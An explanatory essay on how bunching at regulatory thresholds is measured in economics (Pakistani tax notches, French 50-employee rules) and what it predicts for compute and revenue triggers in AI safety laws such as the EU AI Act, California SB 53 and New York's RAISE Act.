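# Bunching at regulatory thresholds: what it predicts for AI compute and revenue triggers

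## Regulatory thresholds and the triggers in AI law

A regulatory threshold is a number at which a rule begins to apply. French labour law has a well-known one at 50 employees. Take a firm with 49 that is considering one more hire. At 50, its staff committee gains wider powers and a budget of its own, the firm has to share profits with its workforce by a legal formula, and any larger round of redundancies needs a formal plan. A firm with 80 employees has much the same duties, so nearly the whole package arrives with the fiftieth person. (French law now lets a firm stay above the line for some time before several of these duties begin; the example leaves that aside.)

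Suppose, for illustration, that each extra employee adds €5,000 a year to profit, and that the duties that begin at 50 employees cost €40,000 a year. Hiring the fiftieth employee would leave the firm €35,000 a year worse off. It would still be €5,000 short at 56 employees, and would only get back to the profit it had at 49 when it reached 57. An owner who expected to grow to 53 or 54 employees would therefore make more by staying at 49. Economists use the term "notch" for this kind of threshold, where total cost jumps.

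If the firm instead had to pay only €2,000 a year for each employee beyond the forty-ninth, its total cost would not jump at the threshold. The fiftieth employee would add €3,000 to profit instead of €5,000, and a firm whose next hire would have added only €1,500 before the charge would stop at forty-nine. This kind of threshold, where only the cost of each further unit changes, is called a kink. Income tax brackets are the usual example. A notch makes some sizes just above the threshold clearly a mistake, which a kink never does, so notches usually give firms a stronger motive to stop exactly at the threshold.

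If many owners reason this way, more firms will have 49 employees than there would be without the rule. Economists call this surplus on the favourable side of a threshold bunching, and they use its size to infer what the rule costs.

The cluster alone does not show how the firms in it got there. Economists call it a real response when a firm changes its activity, for example by turning away a fiftieth worker or buying a machine instead. In a reporting response, the firm hires the fiftieth worker but declares 49. The two firms look identical in data on declared headcount, but only the first has given up output. The difference also matters for a safety rule, because a developer that trains a large model and declares a smaller one exposes the public to the full risk of the large model without the oversight that the rule would require.

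### Training compute

AI laws set thresholds for two quantities: a company's annual revenue and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that chips use for fractions. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

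For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The six comes from counting steps. To process one token, the model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly four operations more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the sum is

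6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations uses 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American states' threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the developer would reach 10^26 by training on about 42 trillion tokens.

The developer chooses both inputs before training starts, so it knows roughly whether a planned model will fall above or below a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this among the advantages of compute for regulators, along with outsiders' ability to verify the figure after training and the expense of large runs, which keeps universities and small companies well below the threshold. But knowing this in advance also gives a developer time to change its plans to avoid the threshold.

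Training compute is also less clearly defined than a headcount, and the article found no agreed standard for measuring it. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, and leave out test runs and later tuning. The EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. The American state laws count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer, but don't mention synthetic data. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is therefore over California's threshold, although the figure people would usually quote for it is under.

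### The lines as of December 2026

A compute trigger is a threshold in AI law set in training compute. The first came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute trigger, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The surviving triggers are in the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, and three American state laws. California enacted SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York followed with its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), and Illinois with SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

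All three states use the same compute and revenue triggers. A "frontier developer" is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. In the table, the EU entries follow the Act as adopted in 2024. The figure for California's cap on fines comes from a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

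| Law | Number | Attaches to | Duties that start there | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | The model, which the Act then presumes to pose "systemic risk"; its provider carries the duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
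| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million revenue | Compute: the model. Revenue: the developer with its affiliates | Compute alone: short transparency report at release; critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both tests: published safety framework; risk assessments in the transparency report; summaries of internal-use risks every three months | $1 million per violation | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
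| New York RAISE Act | Same two numbers | Same | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours. Both tests: also a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two numbers | Same | As in New York. Both tests: also a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
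| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, cumulative, plus further criteria set by the science ministry | The AI system; its developer carries the duties | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; set up monitoring of safety incidents; submit the results to the ministry | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order | In force 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
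| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The model; the company that trained it had to report | Report to the federal government on training plans, security and the results of safety tests | None in the Order itself | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |

Every threshold in the table is formally a notch. A developer at 1.01 × 10^26 operations has the same duties as one at 10^27, and no duty grows with each further operation. The European fine rises with turnover, but this only makes the jump at the threshold larger for bigger companies. The European threshold is also less sharp than the American ones, because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

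How tall the jump is depends, in the three states, on which test a company already meets. Three imaginary companies make this plain.

The first developer has revenue of $300 million and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so it meets only the compute test. When it releases the model, it must publish a report with seven items, most of them trivial: its website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A system card, which developers already publish with a new model, can serve as this report if it contains the seven items. The developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also report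 critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone.

The second company takes in $2 billion a year, and its largest model used 8 × 10^25 operations. It has no obligations under these laws, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have met the compute test.

The third passes both tests. It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and controls catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, from the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) to the risks of using the model inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three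 months, unless it arranges another schedule. In New York and Illinois, it must also file a disclosure statement listing its larger owners and pay part of what the regulator spends on the law.

The $2 billion company therefore has the most at stake when it plans its next model, because crossing 10^26 operations would trigger the full set of duties at once. Crossing the compute threshold added few duties for the $300 million company. Its larger notch is at $500 million of revenue, and the duties there would take effect with a delay because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

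Penalties widen the gap between large frontier developers and smaller ones. In New York and Illinois, the fines of $1 million and $3 million apply only to large frontier developers. California's law seems to work the same way, since its penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), opens with "A large frontier developer that fails to publish". A smaller developer that hides an incident would break the law in New York or Illinois without risking any of these fines. The daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither the New York nor the Illinois act defines.

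Legislators have lowered the notches by cutting penalties. SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million before enactment, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act with fines of $10 million and $30 million, and an amendment in March 2026 reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. According to Morrison Foerster, the same amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of "large" developers with the $500 million revenue test. The change spares companies that train very large models on little revenue from New York's heaviest duties unless their revenue crosses that threshold.

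A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue. The European ceiling is much higher, at the greater of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which are equal at a turnover of €500 million. South Korea's fine is negligible for any company that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. But fines are only part of compliance cost, which also includes staff time, delay, disclosure and legal exposure, and a company that intends to obey the law expects to pay no fines. The size of the penalty is therefore a better guide to the temptation to cross the threshold quietly than to the temptation to stay below it.

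Illinois's notch will grow over time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state as the third to pass such a law and the first to require independent safety audits. The audit and framework duties both begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later. The framework duty adds little for a company that already publishes a framework for California. The audit adds more, because the company has to give an outside firm access to unredacted documents and publish the audit report with redactions.

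The state thresholds have not changed since October 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide written after mid-November, gives the same 10^26 and $500 million. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to enrol. A California review or a federal law could still change the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. Its notice, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. The recommendation goes to the legislature and changes nothing by itself. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney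 General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), written in late November, says congressional majorities promise a federal law and describes the three state laws as the de facto national standard in the meantime.

Few models are near the American threshold of 10^26 yet. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful exceed it and cites a projection by unnamed analysts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Such growth would be consistent with the past trend in compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a developer would go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about a year and a half.

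Many more companies will therefore soon have to decide how to respond to these thresholds. Predictions differ on whether they will gather just below 10^25, 10^26 or $500 million, and on what they would change to get there. One view, which draws on the French firms at 49 employees, is that developers will hold back by training smaller models than they wanted or slowing their own growth. Others expect developers to train the models they had planned and alter the reported figure, for instance by leaving a stage of training out of the count. The history of cars and chips suggests that producers will redesign the product so that it falls on the favourable side of the line but keeps most of what customers pay for. Some think the leading developers will cross the thresholds anyway, because a larger model is worth far more to them than the cost of complying.

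## How economists turn a cluster of firms into an estimate

Developers that hold back, alter their figures or redesign their models would cluster just below the threshold, while those that cross anyway would leave no cluster. Economists have a standard method, taken from research on income tax, for measuring such clusters and working out how strong a response produced them. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, applied it to American tax returns. Raj Chetty and three co-authors used a version of it on Danish records in 2011, and Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, extended it to notches. The steps are much the same for firms as for taxpayers.

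### From a histogram to a distance

Researchers first sort all cases by size into narrow bins of equal width and count the cases in each. The counts usually form a fairly smooth curve with a spike at the threshold. To measure the spike, researchers need the counterfactual distribution, which is the spread of sizes that would exist without the threshold. They can't observe it, so they estimate it from the bins far enough from the threshold that the rule doesn't affect them. They leave out a window around the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the remaining bins, and extend the curve across the window.

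Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, a thesis that includes a version of the joint article with Kleven, writes the curve as a polynomial:

count in bin j = β₀ + β₁z_j + β₂z_j² + … + β_p z_j^p + a separate term for each bin in the window + error

Here z_j is the size that bin j stands for. The separate terms absorb whatever happens inside the window, so those bins have no influence on the curve. Dropping these terms from the fitted equation leaves the counterfactual. (Economists who study firm sizes often replace the polynomial with a power law, a steeply falling curve.)

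The excess mass is the number of cases just below the line beyond what the curve predicts, and the missing mass is the shortfall above the line. At a notch, researchers can usually see where the spike begins, which gives them the lower edge of the window, but the upper edge is harder to see because the shortfall fades out gradually. Since every extra case below the line must have come from above it, they raise the upper edge in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the missing mass equals the excess mass. At a kink, they generally choose both edges by looking at the graph.

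Round numbers can inflate the estimate. Many self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in whole thousands, and the tax thresholds were round numbers too, so part of the spike at each threshold had nothing to do with tax. To correct for this, Kleven and Waseem separately analysed people who did not round and, in the full sample, compared the spikes at thresholds with those at similar round numbers that were not thresholds. Anyone looking for a cluster at $500 million of revenue would have to make a similar correction if companies reported rounded figures.

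Excess mass becomes more useful once researchers turn it into a distance. Suppose a rule costs every firm above the line the same lump sum. A firm that wanted to be slightly larger than the line gives up little profit by shrinking to it and avoids the whole cost, while a firm that wanted to be far larger would give up too much. The marginal buncher is the firm for which crossing and staying below are equally good. Every firm whose preferred size lay between the line and the marginal buncher's preferred size moves to the line, so the number of extra firms there is roughly the number that would otherwise have been spread over that interval:

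excess mass ≈ counterfactual density at the line × distance moved by the marginal buncher

In symbols, B ≈ h₀ × Δz, so Δz ≈ B / h₀. If each bin would have held 100 firms without the rule and there are 300 extra firms at the line, the marginal buncher moved 300 / 100 = 3 bins. This assumes the counterfactual is flat near the line. If it fell from 100 firms in the first bin above the line to 90, 80 and 70 in the next three, the first three bins would supply only 270 firms, and the marginal buncher would have come from almost halfway through the fourth.

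The marginal buncher is indifferent between staying below the threshold and crossing it, so the profit it gives up by staying small equals what the rule would cost it if it crossed. A researcher who knows how profit varies with size can calculate that cost from the distance between the threshold and the size the firm would have chosen without the rule.

Tax economists usually want an elasticity instead, the percentage change in income for each 1% change in the share of an extra dollar that a taxpayer keeps. In the American tax data for the 1960s, married couples paid nothing on an extra dollar below the first tax bracket and an average of 16 cents just above it. If the marginal buncher cut reported income by 3% in response to this 16% drop in the share kept, the elasticity would be 3 / 16, or about 0.19. Saez's preferred estimate for this threshold was 0.17. Of the other kinks he examined,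 only the first kink in the Earned Income Tax Credit, a cash transfer to low earners, had a clear cluster, made up entirely of self-employed people. Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could account for it.

### The cases left in the dominated range

A notch creates a dominated range just above the threshold, where a firm would earn more by moving back to it. In the earlier French illustration, this range ran from 50 to 56 employees. Pakistan's tax law also created one. A self-employed person who earned one rupee over 500,000 owed an extra 12,500 rupees and kept 87.5% of each further rupee. They therefore had to earn another 14,286 rupees (12,500 / 0.875) to break even.

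The marginal buncher usually comes from beyond the dominated range. A firm that wanted 60 employees might still prefer 49, because the last few hires before 60 would add very little profit.

Without friction, the dominated range would be empty. Friction is anything that stops a firm from adjusting although it would gain, such as inattention or the cost of changing plans. Kleven and Waseem measured it by dividing the number of people actually in the range by the number that the counterfactual predicted there. If the counterfactual predicts 100 firms per bin and 40 are still there, friction has held back 40%. The other 60% produced the whole cluster, so the formula becomes

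Δz ≈ B / (h₀ × (1 − share held back)) = 300 / (100 × 0.6) = 5 bins.

In this invented example, the cluster is the same size with and without friction, but the bins above the line differ:

| | Bin at the line | 1 above | 2 above | 3 above | 4 above | 5 above | 6 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule, no friction | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
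| Rule, 40% held back | 400 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

A kink has no dominated range, so researchers can't make this correction there. Kleven and Waseem (2012) pointed out in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier version of their article, that a strong response with a lot of friction can produce the same cluster at a kink as a weak response with none.

The corrected distance is probably still too low. Firms farther above the line gain less by moving back, so smaller obstacles can stop them, and the share held back probably rises with distance. Kleven and Waseem therefore treated this estimate as a lower bound. For an upper bound, they used the point where the observed distribution rejoins the counterfactual, which marks how far the most responsive people moved.

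A growing firm might also accept a year in the dominated range because it expects to be much larger soon. This would look like friction even though the owner had made no mistake. The gain from future growth is smallest just above the line, so Kleven and Waseem measured friction again in the lower half of the range to check for this. At the 500,000-rupee threshold, the share held back by friction was 51% over the full range and 53% in the lower half, which suggests that expected growth had little effect.

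The method does not capture people who respond by leaving altogether, for example by moving into the informal economy. Someone who would otherwise be just above the threshold would rather move down to it than leave, so departures reduce the number of people further above it and add nothing to the cluster.

### What happened at Pakistan's tax notches

Pakistan's income tax suited the method unusually well because it applied a single rate to a person's whole income and raised that rate at each bracket boundary, which made every boundary a notch. Self-employed people faced thirteen notches, and wage earners faced twenty until their schedule changed in 2008. Kleven and Waseem obtained all personal income tax returns for 2006 to 2009, about four million.

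Taxpayers clustered sharply below every notch analysed, and there were fewer than expected above it. At the four upper notches for the self-employed, the excess mass below the notch was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the counterfactual distribution. For wage earners, whose notches were smaller and whose employers reported most of their income to the tax authority, it was 0.3 to 0.8 times that height.

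The table gives some of the estimates from Waseem's thesis, in rupees, for people who did not report rounded incomes. The last two columns are the lower and upper bounds.

| Group | Threshold | Rise in tax rate (points) | Dominated range | Share held back | Income response | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 300,000 | 2.5 | 8,108 | 68% | 27,500–36,000 | 0.107–0.188 |
| Self-employed | 400,000 | 2.5 | 11,111 | 71% | 29,500–42,000 | 0.065–0.171 |
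| Self-employed | 500,000 | 2.5 | 14,286 | 51% | 30,500–40,000 | 0.062–0.079 |
| Self-employed | 600,000 | 2.5 | 17,647 | 86% | 31,500–35,500 | 0.025–0.035 |
| Wage earners | 400,000 | 1.0 | 4,145 | 91% | 9,000–12,000 | 0.024–0.031 |
| Wage earners | 500,000 | 1.0 | 5,236 | 89% | 11,000–16,500 | 0.035–0.038 |
| Wage earners | 700,000 | 1.5 | 11,351 | 87% | 12,500–18,000 | 0.001–0.010 |

Friction held back a majority of people at every notch in the table. Kleven and Waseem calculated that without it, the clusters at the four upper notches for the self-employed would have been two to seven times larger, and those for wage earners about ten times larger. When the multiplier is that large, a small error in the share held back changes it substantially. If the share is 90%, the researcher multiplies the cluster by 10, but if it is 92%, the multiplier is 12.5.

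Some of the friction came from misunderstanding. Among self-employed people in dominated ranges, 15% to 30% filed returns on which the tax did not match the income they declared, compared with 5% to 10% of those in the bunching ranges. Friction also seems to fade with experience. Among the non-rounders who filed every year, the share in dominated ranges fell from 4.3% in 2006 to 3.6% in 2009, while the share in bunching ranges rose from 25.2% to 32%. Almost nobody stayed in a dominated range for three years. A cluster measured soon after a rule takes effect, as any cluster at California's thresholds would be now, may therefore understate the eventual response.

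The elasticities in the table are small even though the clusters were large. Take a self-employed person who would have earned 530,500 rupees without the notch at 500,000. At the 12.5% rate above the line, they would pay about 66,300 rupees in tax on that income, compared with 50,000 if they earned exactly 500,000. Tax would take more than half of their last 30,500 rupees, rather than the tenth it would take if the lower rate had continued. Cutting income by 6% is a modest response to such a strong incentive. Similarly, a regulatory notch could produce a conspicuous cluster even if firms would hardly react to the same cost spread evenly over all sizes.

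Kleven and Waseem separated real changes in earnings from changes in reporting by comparing the taxable income on wage earners' tax returns with the wages their employers reported, which are much harder to falsify. They attributed about two-thirds of the response to real changes in earnings.

### Would the cluster have been there anyway?

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that a cluster alone cannot show how strongly people respond. This is easiest to see at a kink, where each extra dollar above the line is worth less. The people who move to the line come from an interval just above it, and people higher up scale back too, filling the gap. The researcher can count the people at the line but can't see how wide the interval was or how many people it would have held without the kink.

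Suppose 300 firms have moved to a kink. They could have come from six bins that would have held 50 firms each, which would be a strong response, or from a single bin that would have held 300, which would be a weak response by many firms that wanted roughly that size anyway. The count at the kink cannot distinguish these cases because it depends on both the strength of the response and how many firms would have been in each bin without the kink. Blomquist and colleagues prove, for the model of taxpayer behaviour that most of these studies use, that any positive elasticity fits the whole observed distribution if one chooses a suitable, perfectly smooth distribution of preferences. The cluster still shows that people responded to some extent, provided preferences are smooth around the kink.

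The fitted curve seems to solve this problem only because it assumes how many people would have been in the interval. Saez drew a straight line across it, and Chetty and his co-authors fitted a polynomial to the bins outside the window. Saez, and later Kleven in a 2016 review of the method, defended such shortcuts by arguing that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this is circular, because the length of the interval depends on the elasticity the researcher is trying to estimate.

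They then went back to the 1960s American tax data and varied the width of the window. Besides using the straight-line and polynomial methods, they calculated every elasticity consistent with a weaker assumption, that the density of preferences inside the window stays between its values at the two edges.

| Window on each side of the line | Straight line | Polynomial | Range under the weaker assumption |
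|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036–0.144 |
| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0–0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0–0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0–1.516 |

Blomquist and colleagues judged by eye that the kink might still affect the distribution more than $2,000 away, but not more than $4,000 away. With the $4,000 window, the data are compatible with both almost no response and a very large one. Even the estimates from the two conventional methods roughly triple or quadruple between the narrowest window and the widest.

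Other economists have looked for weaker, more believable assumptions that still give a useful answer. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, limit how steeply the hidden distribution can rise or fall. With that limit, the number of people at the kink sets a minimum and a maximum width for the interval, and therefore a minimum and a maximum elasticity. For married, self-employed recipients of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a conservative limit on the slope gave an elasticity of at least 0.48. The straight-line method gave 0.77, and a model that also used information about each household gave 0.55. An elasticity of 0.48 implies an optimal top tax rate of 48%, while 0.77 implies 37%. For unmarried self-employed people, the result hardly depended on the method. Bertanha and colleagues recommend routinely comparing several methods, since the data can't show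 which assumption is right.

Bertanha and colleagues show that a notch does identify the elasticity in the standard model. People leave an interval above the threshold empty, and its width measures how far they moved, regardless of how many people would otherwise have been there. Blomquist and colleagues accept the proof but object that it relies on a particular formula for preferences and that real data seldom contain an empty interval.

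Evidence from Pakistan supports their second point. Income distributions dipped above the notches, but friction left many people there. Researchers then have to compare the density in the dip with the counterfactual, which again requires an assumption about the counterfactual's shape. They can't test that shape independently by checking that excess mass equals missing mass, because they set the window to make the two equal. Still, a notch provides more information than a kink. The dominated range provides a measure of friction that holds for anyone who prefers more money and less work. The estimates for non-rounders also changed little when Kleven and Waseem tried other polynomials.

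### Diffuse clusters and small samples

The simplest version of the method assumes that people who respond land exactly on the line, but often they can't, or they leave a margin. Pakistan taxed people at the higher self-employed rates if at least half their income came from self-employment, and many of those who moved below that line ended up well below it. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) builds this imprecision into the estimator by replacing the edges of the window with a single "lumpiness parameter". In the paper's simulations, conventional methods could underestimate elasticities and overstate the precision of the estimates.

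Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, studied small kinks, where few people bunch. He found that the smallest worst-case error any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor and a fixed ceiling,

√((γ + d) / (n × d²)) + d^s

where n is the number of cases, d is the size of the change in incentives, γ is the share of cases at the threshold for reasons unrelated to the rule, and s, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the hidden distribution is. The square root is sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. The d^s comes from the objection by Blomquist and colleagues, since it reflects what the hidden interval might contain, and more data do not reduce it. A smaller kink hides a shorter interval but moves fewer people, so one kind of error falls as the other rises.

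Standard confidence intervals also fail in this setting. When a sample contains no bunchers, the usual interval shrinks to the single point zero. If the expected number of bunchers is one, this happens in about 37% of samples, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value at most 63% of the time. Huang proposes a wider interval that uses exact probabilities for small counts and explicitly allows for the unknown shape. It has its stated coverage even when nobody bunches, but it may be too wide to be useful, and researchers have to supply the smoothness assumption themselves. His theory covers kinks with exact choices, and he tested it only on simulated data. Compute triggers are notches, but very small counts will be a problem for them too.

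### When the line moves

Researchers can avoid much of the dispute over the fitted curve if the government changes the rule. Blomquist and colleagues state in a 2017 working paper that variation in tax schedules can identify the elasticity, provided the distribution of preferences stays the same. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) describes how economists use the distribution from another year, or from a jurisdiction without the threshold, as the counterfactual.

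Pakistan's corporate tax offered a clean test of whether a kink causes bunching. Large firms paid either 35% of profit or 0.5% of turnover, whichever was more. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover, which created a kink at that point. According to another chapter of Waseem's thesis, the excess mass there was 4.44 times the average counterfactual density. The government abolished the turnover tax in 2008, and the figure fell to 0.02. It brought the tax back the next year and in 2010 doubled the rate to 1%, which moved the kink to 2.86%. Excess mass of 2.05 times the counterfactual density then appeared at the new kink.

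The size of the original cluster was less certain. The estimate varied from 3.92 to 6.05 depending on the order of the polynomial, and from 1.83 to 4.44 depending on the number of bins left out. But no choice of curve could explain why the cluster disappeared with the tax and then reappeared at a different profit rate.

A 2008 reform in Pakistan gave a similar result for wage earners' tax notches. It let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and a new one, and this choice in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. Kleven and Waseem found that the cluster and the missing mass disappeared at the old notches, while any bunching at the new kinks was too small to distinguish from chance.

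Such comparisons assume that the rest of the distribution does not change. That assumption is reasonable for profit rates over a few years but weak for training compute, because developers keep training much larger models.

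## The view that firms hold back real growth

Most of the evidence that thresholds keep firms smaller than they would otherwise be comes from France. *Les seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés* (Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, 2010), a working paper from the national statistics institute, reports that 1,602 firms had 49 employees in the 2006 tax records and only 679 had 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) makes the fullest case that this drop reflects growth that never happened. It uses tax records on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and its main estimates come from the 41,067 manufacturers that had 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000.

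In those years, a firm that reached 50 employees had to:

- set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll;
- set up a committee on health, safety and working conditions;
- accept a union representative if its workers wanted one;
- share profits with its workforce;
- bear greater liability for workplace accidents;
- send the authorities a detailed report on all its employment contracts every month;
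- follow a much more expensive procedure to dismiss ten or more people at once;
- carry out a formal professional assessment of every worker over 45.

Several of these duties cost more in a larger firm. The works council's budget rises with payroll, for instance, and a firm with 500 employees must carry out more assessments than a firm with 50. Garicano and colleagues therefore allowed for both a fixed cost and a cost that grows with each worker.

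### How the model separates the two costs

The model starts from an idea of the economist Robert Lucas, that people differ in managerial ability and that abler managers run larger firms. Managers have limited attention, so each further worker adds less output than the one before. With n workers, a manager of ability α earns

profit = α × n^θ − w × n, with up to 49 workers

profit = α × n^θ − τ × w × n − F, with 50 or more.

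Here w is the yearly wage, and θ measures how strongly output rises with the size of the workforce. The regulation adds a fixed cost F and multiplies the whole wage bill by τ, so τ = 1.023 is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

People then fall into four groups by ability. The least able work for someone else. The next group run small firms and choose their size freely. The third group keep their firms at 49 workers, though without the rule they would have wanted between 50 and about 66 at the same wage (on the paper's estimates). The ablest accept the cost and run larger firms, but with fewer workers than they would have hired without it. Because the rule leads larger firms to hire less, wages fall and small firms can afford more workers.

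Without the rule, firm sizes would roughly follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n workers is proportional to n^−β. A power law is a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. The two costs distort the line in different ways.

If crossing the 50-worker threshold cost only a fixed fee, the number of firms would spike at 49 workers and dip just above that, as at any notch. A manager who paid the fee would face the same cost for each further worker as before, and so would choose the same size. Beyond the dip, the number of firms would return to the original line.

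A per-worker cost also produces a spike and a valley, because hiring the fiftieth worker makes the firm pay for all fifty. But this cost still discourages hiring in a firm of 500, so the whole line beyond the valley shifts down. The number of firms at each size there is multiplied by

T = τ^(−(β − 1) / (1 − θ)).

With β = 1.8 and θ = 0.8, the exponent is −4, and 1.023^−4 is about 0.91. A 2.3% tax therefore leaves about 9% fewer firms at each size beyond the valley than the line through the small firms predicts. The size of this shift gives the per-worker cost. The spike and the width of the valley reflect the total cost of crossing the threshold, and any part of it that the per-worker cost does not explain must be the fixed cost.

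In the real data, the cluster begins at about 46 employees and the valley still contains firms. Garicano and colleagues attribute both mainly to errors in measuring headcount, since the laws count employees slightly differently. Kleven and Waseem would have interpreted the firms in the valley as a sign of friction.

### A small jump and a lasting cost

Garicano and colleagues found that the valley ended at about 59 employees and that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The fixed cost was negative, at −94% of one worker's yearly wage. The rules therefore cost a firm with 50 employees 21% of one wage (50 × 2.3% − 94%), or roughly €6,700 a year at the paper's average wage of €31,912. Each additional worker added 2.3% of a wage.

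So the jump in cost at the threshold was small, and most of the burden came as firms grew past it. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the fixed cost is negative because gathering data for the authorities also helps a firm organise its work. Friction could also produce a negative estimate. If some firms were unable to shrink to 49 employees, the spike would be smaller than the downward shift implies, and fitting the model to both would give a negative fixed cost.

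As a check, they compared two amounts that should be equal for the marginal buncher. They calculated that the rules would cost a firm €13,863 if it grew from 49 to 59 employees. Using company accounts, they calculated that firms at the larger size made €13,521 more profit.

The 2.3% estimate depends on θ, which Garicano and colleagues could not estimate from the size data, so they took a value of 0.8 from earlier research. With θ = 0.5 the implied tax is 5.9%, and with θ = 0.9 it is 0.7%, although the model then fits the data less well. When θ is higher, output keeps up better with the workforce, so even a small tax changes a firm's best size enough to explain the observed shift. The estimate also varied by sector, from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport.

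Other patterns suggest that firms really did stop hiring. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Firms just below the line were unusually productive for their size, as we would expect if some had managers able to run a larger firm. They also invested more per worker, and annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710, which suggests that owners used machines and overtime instead of hiring a fiftieth employee. The spike also appeared among independent firms, so companies splitting into subsidiaries can't explain all of it.

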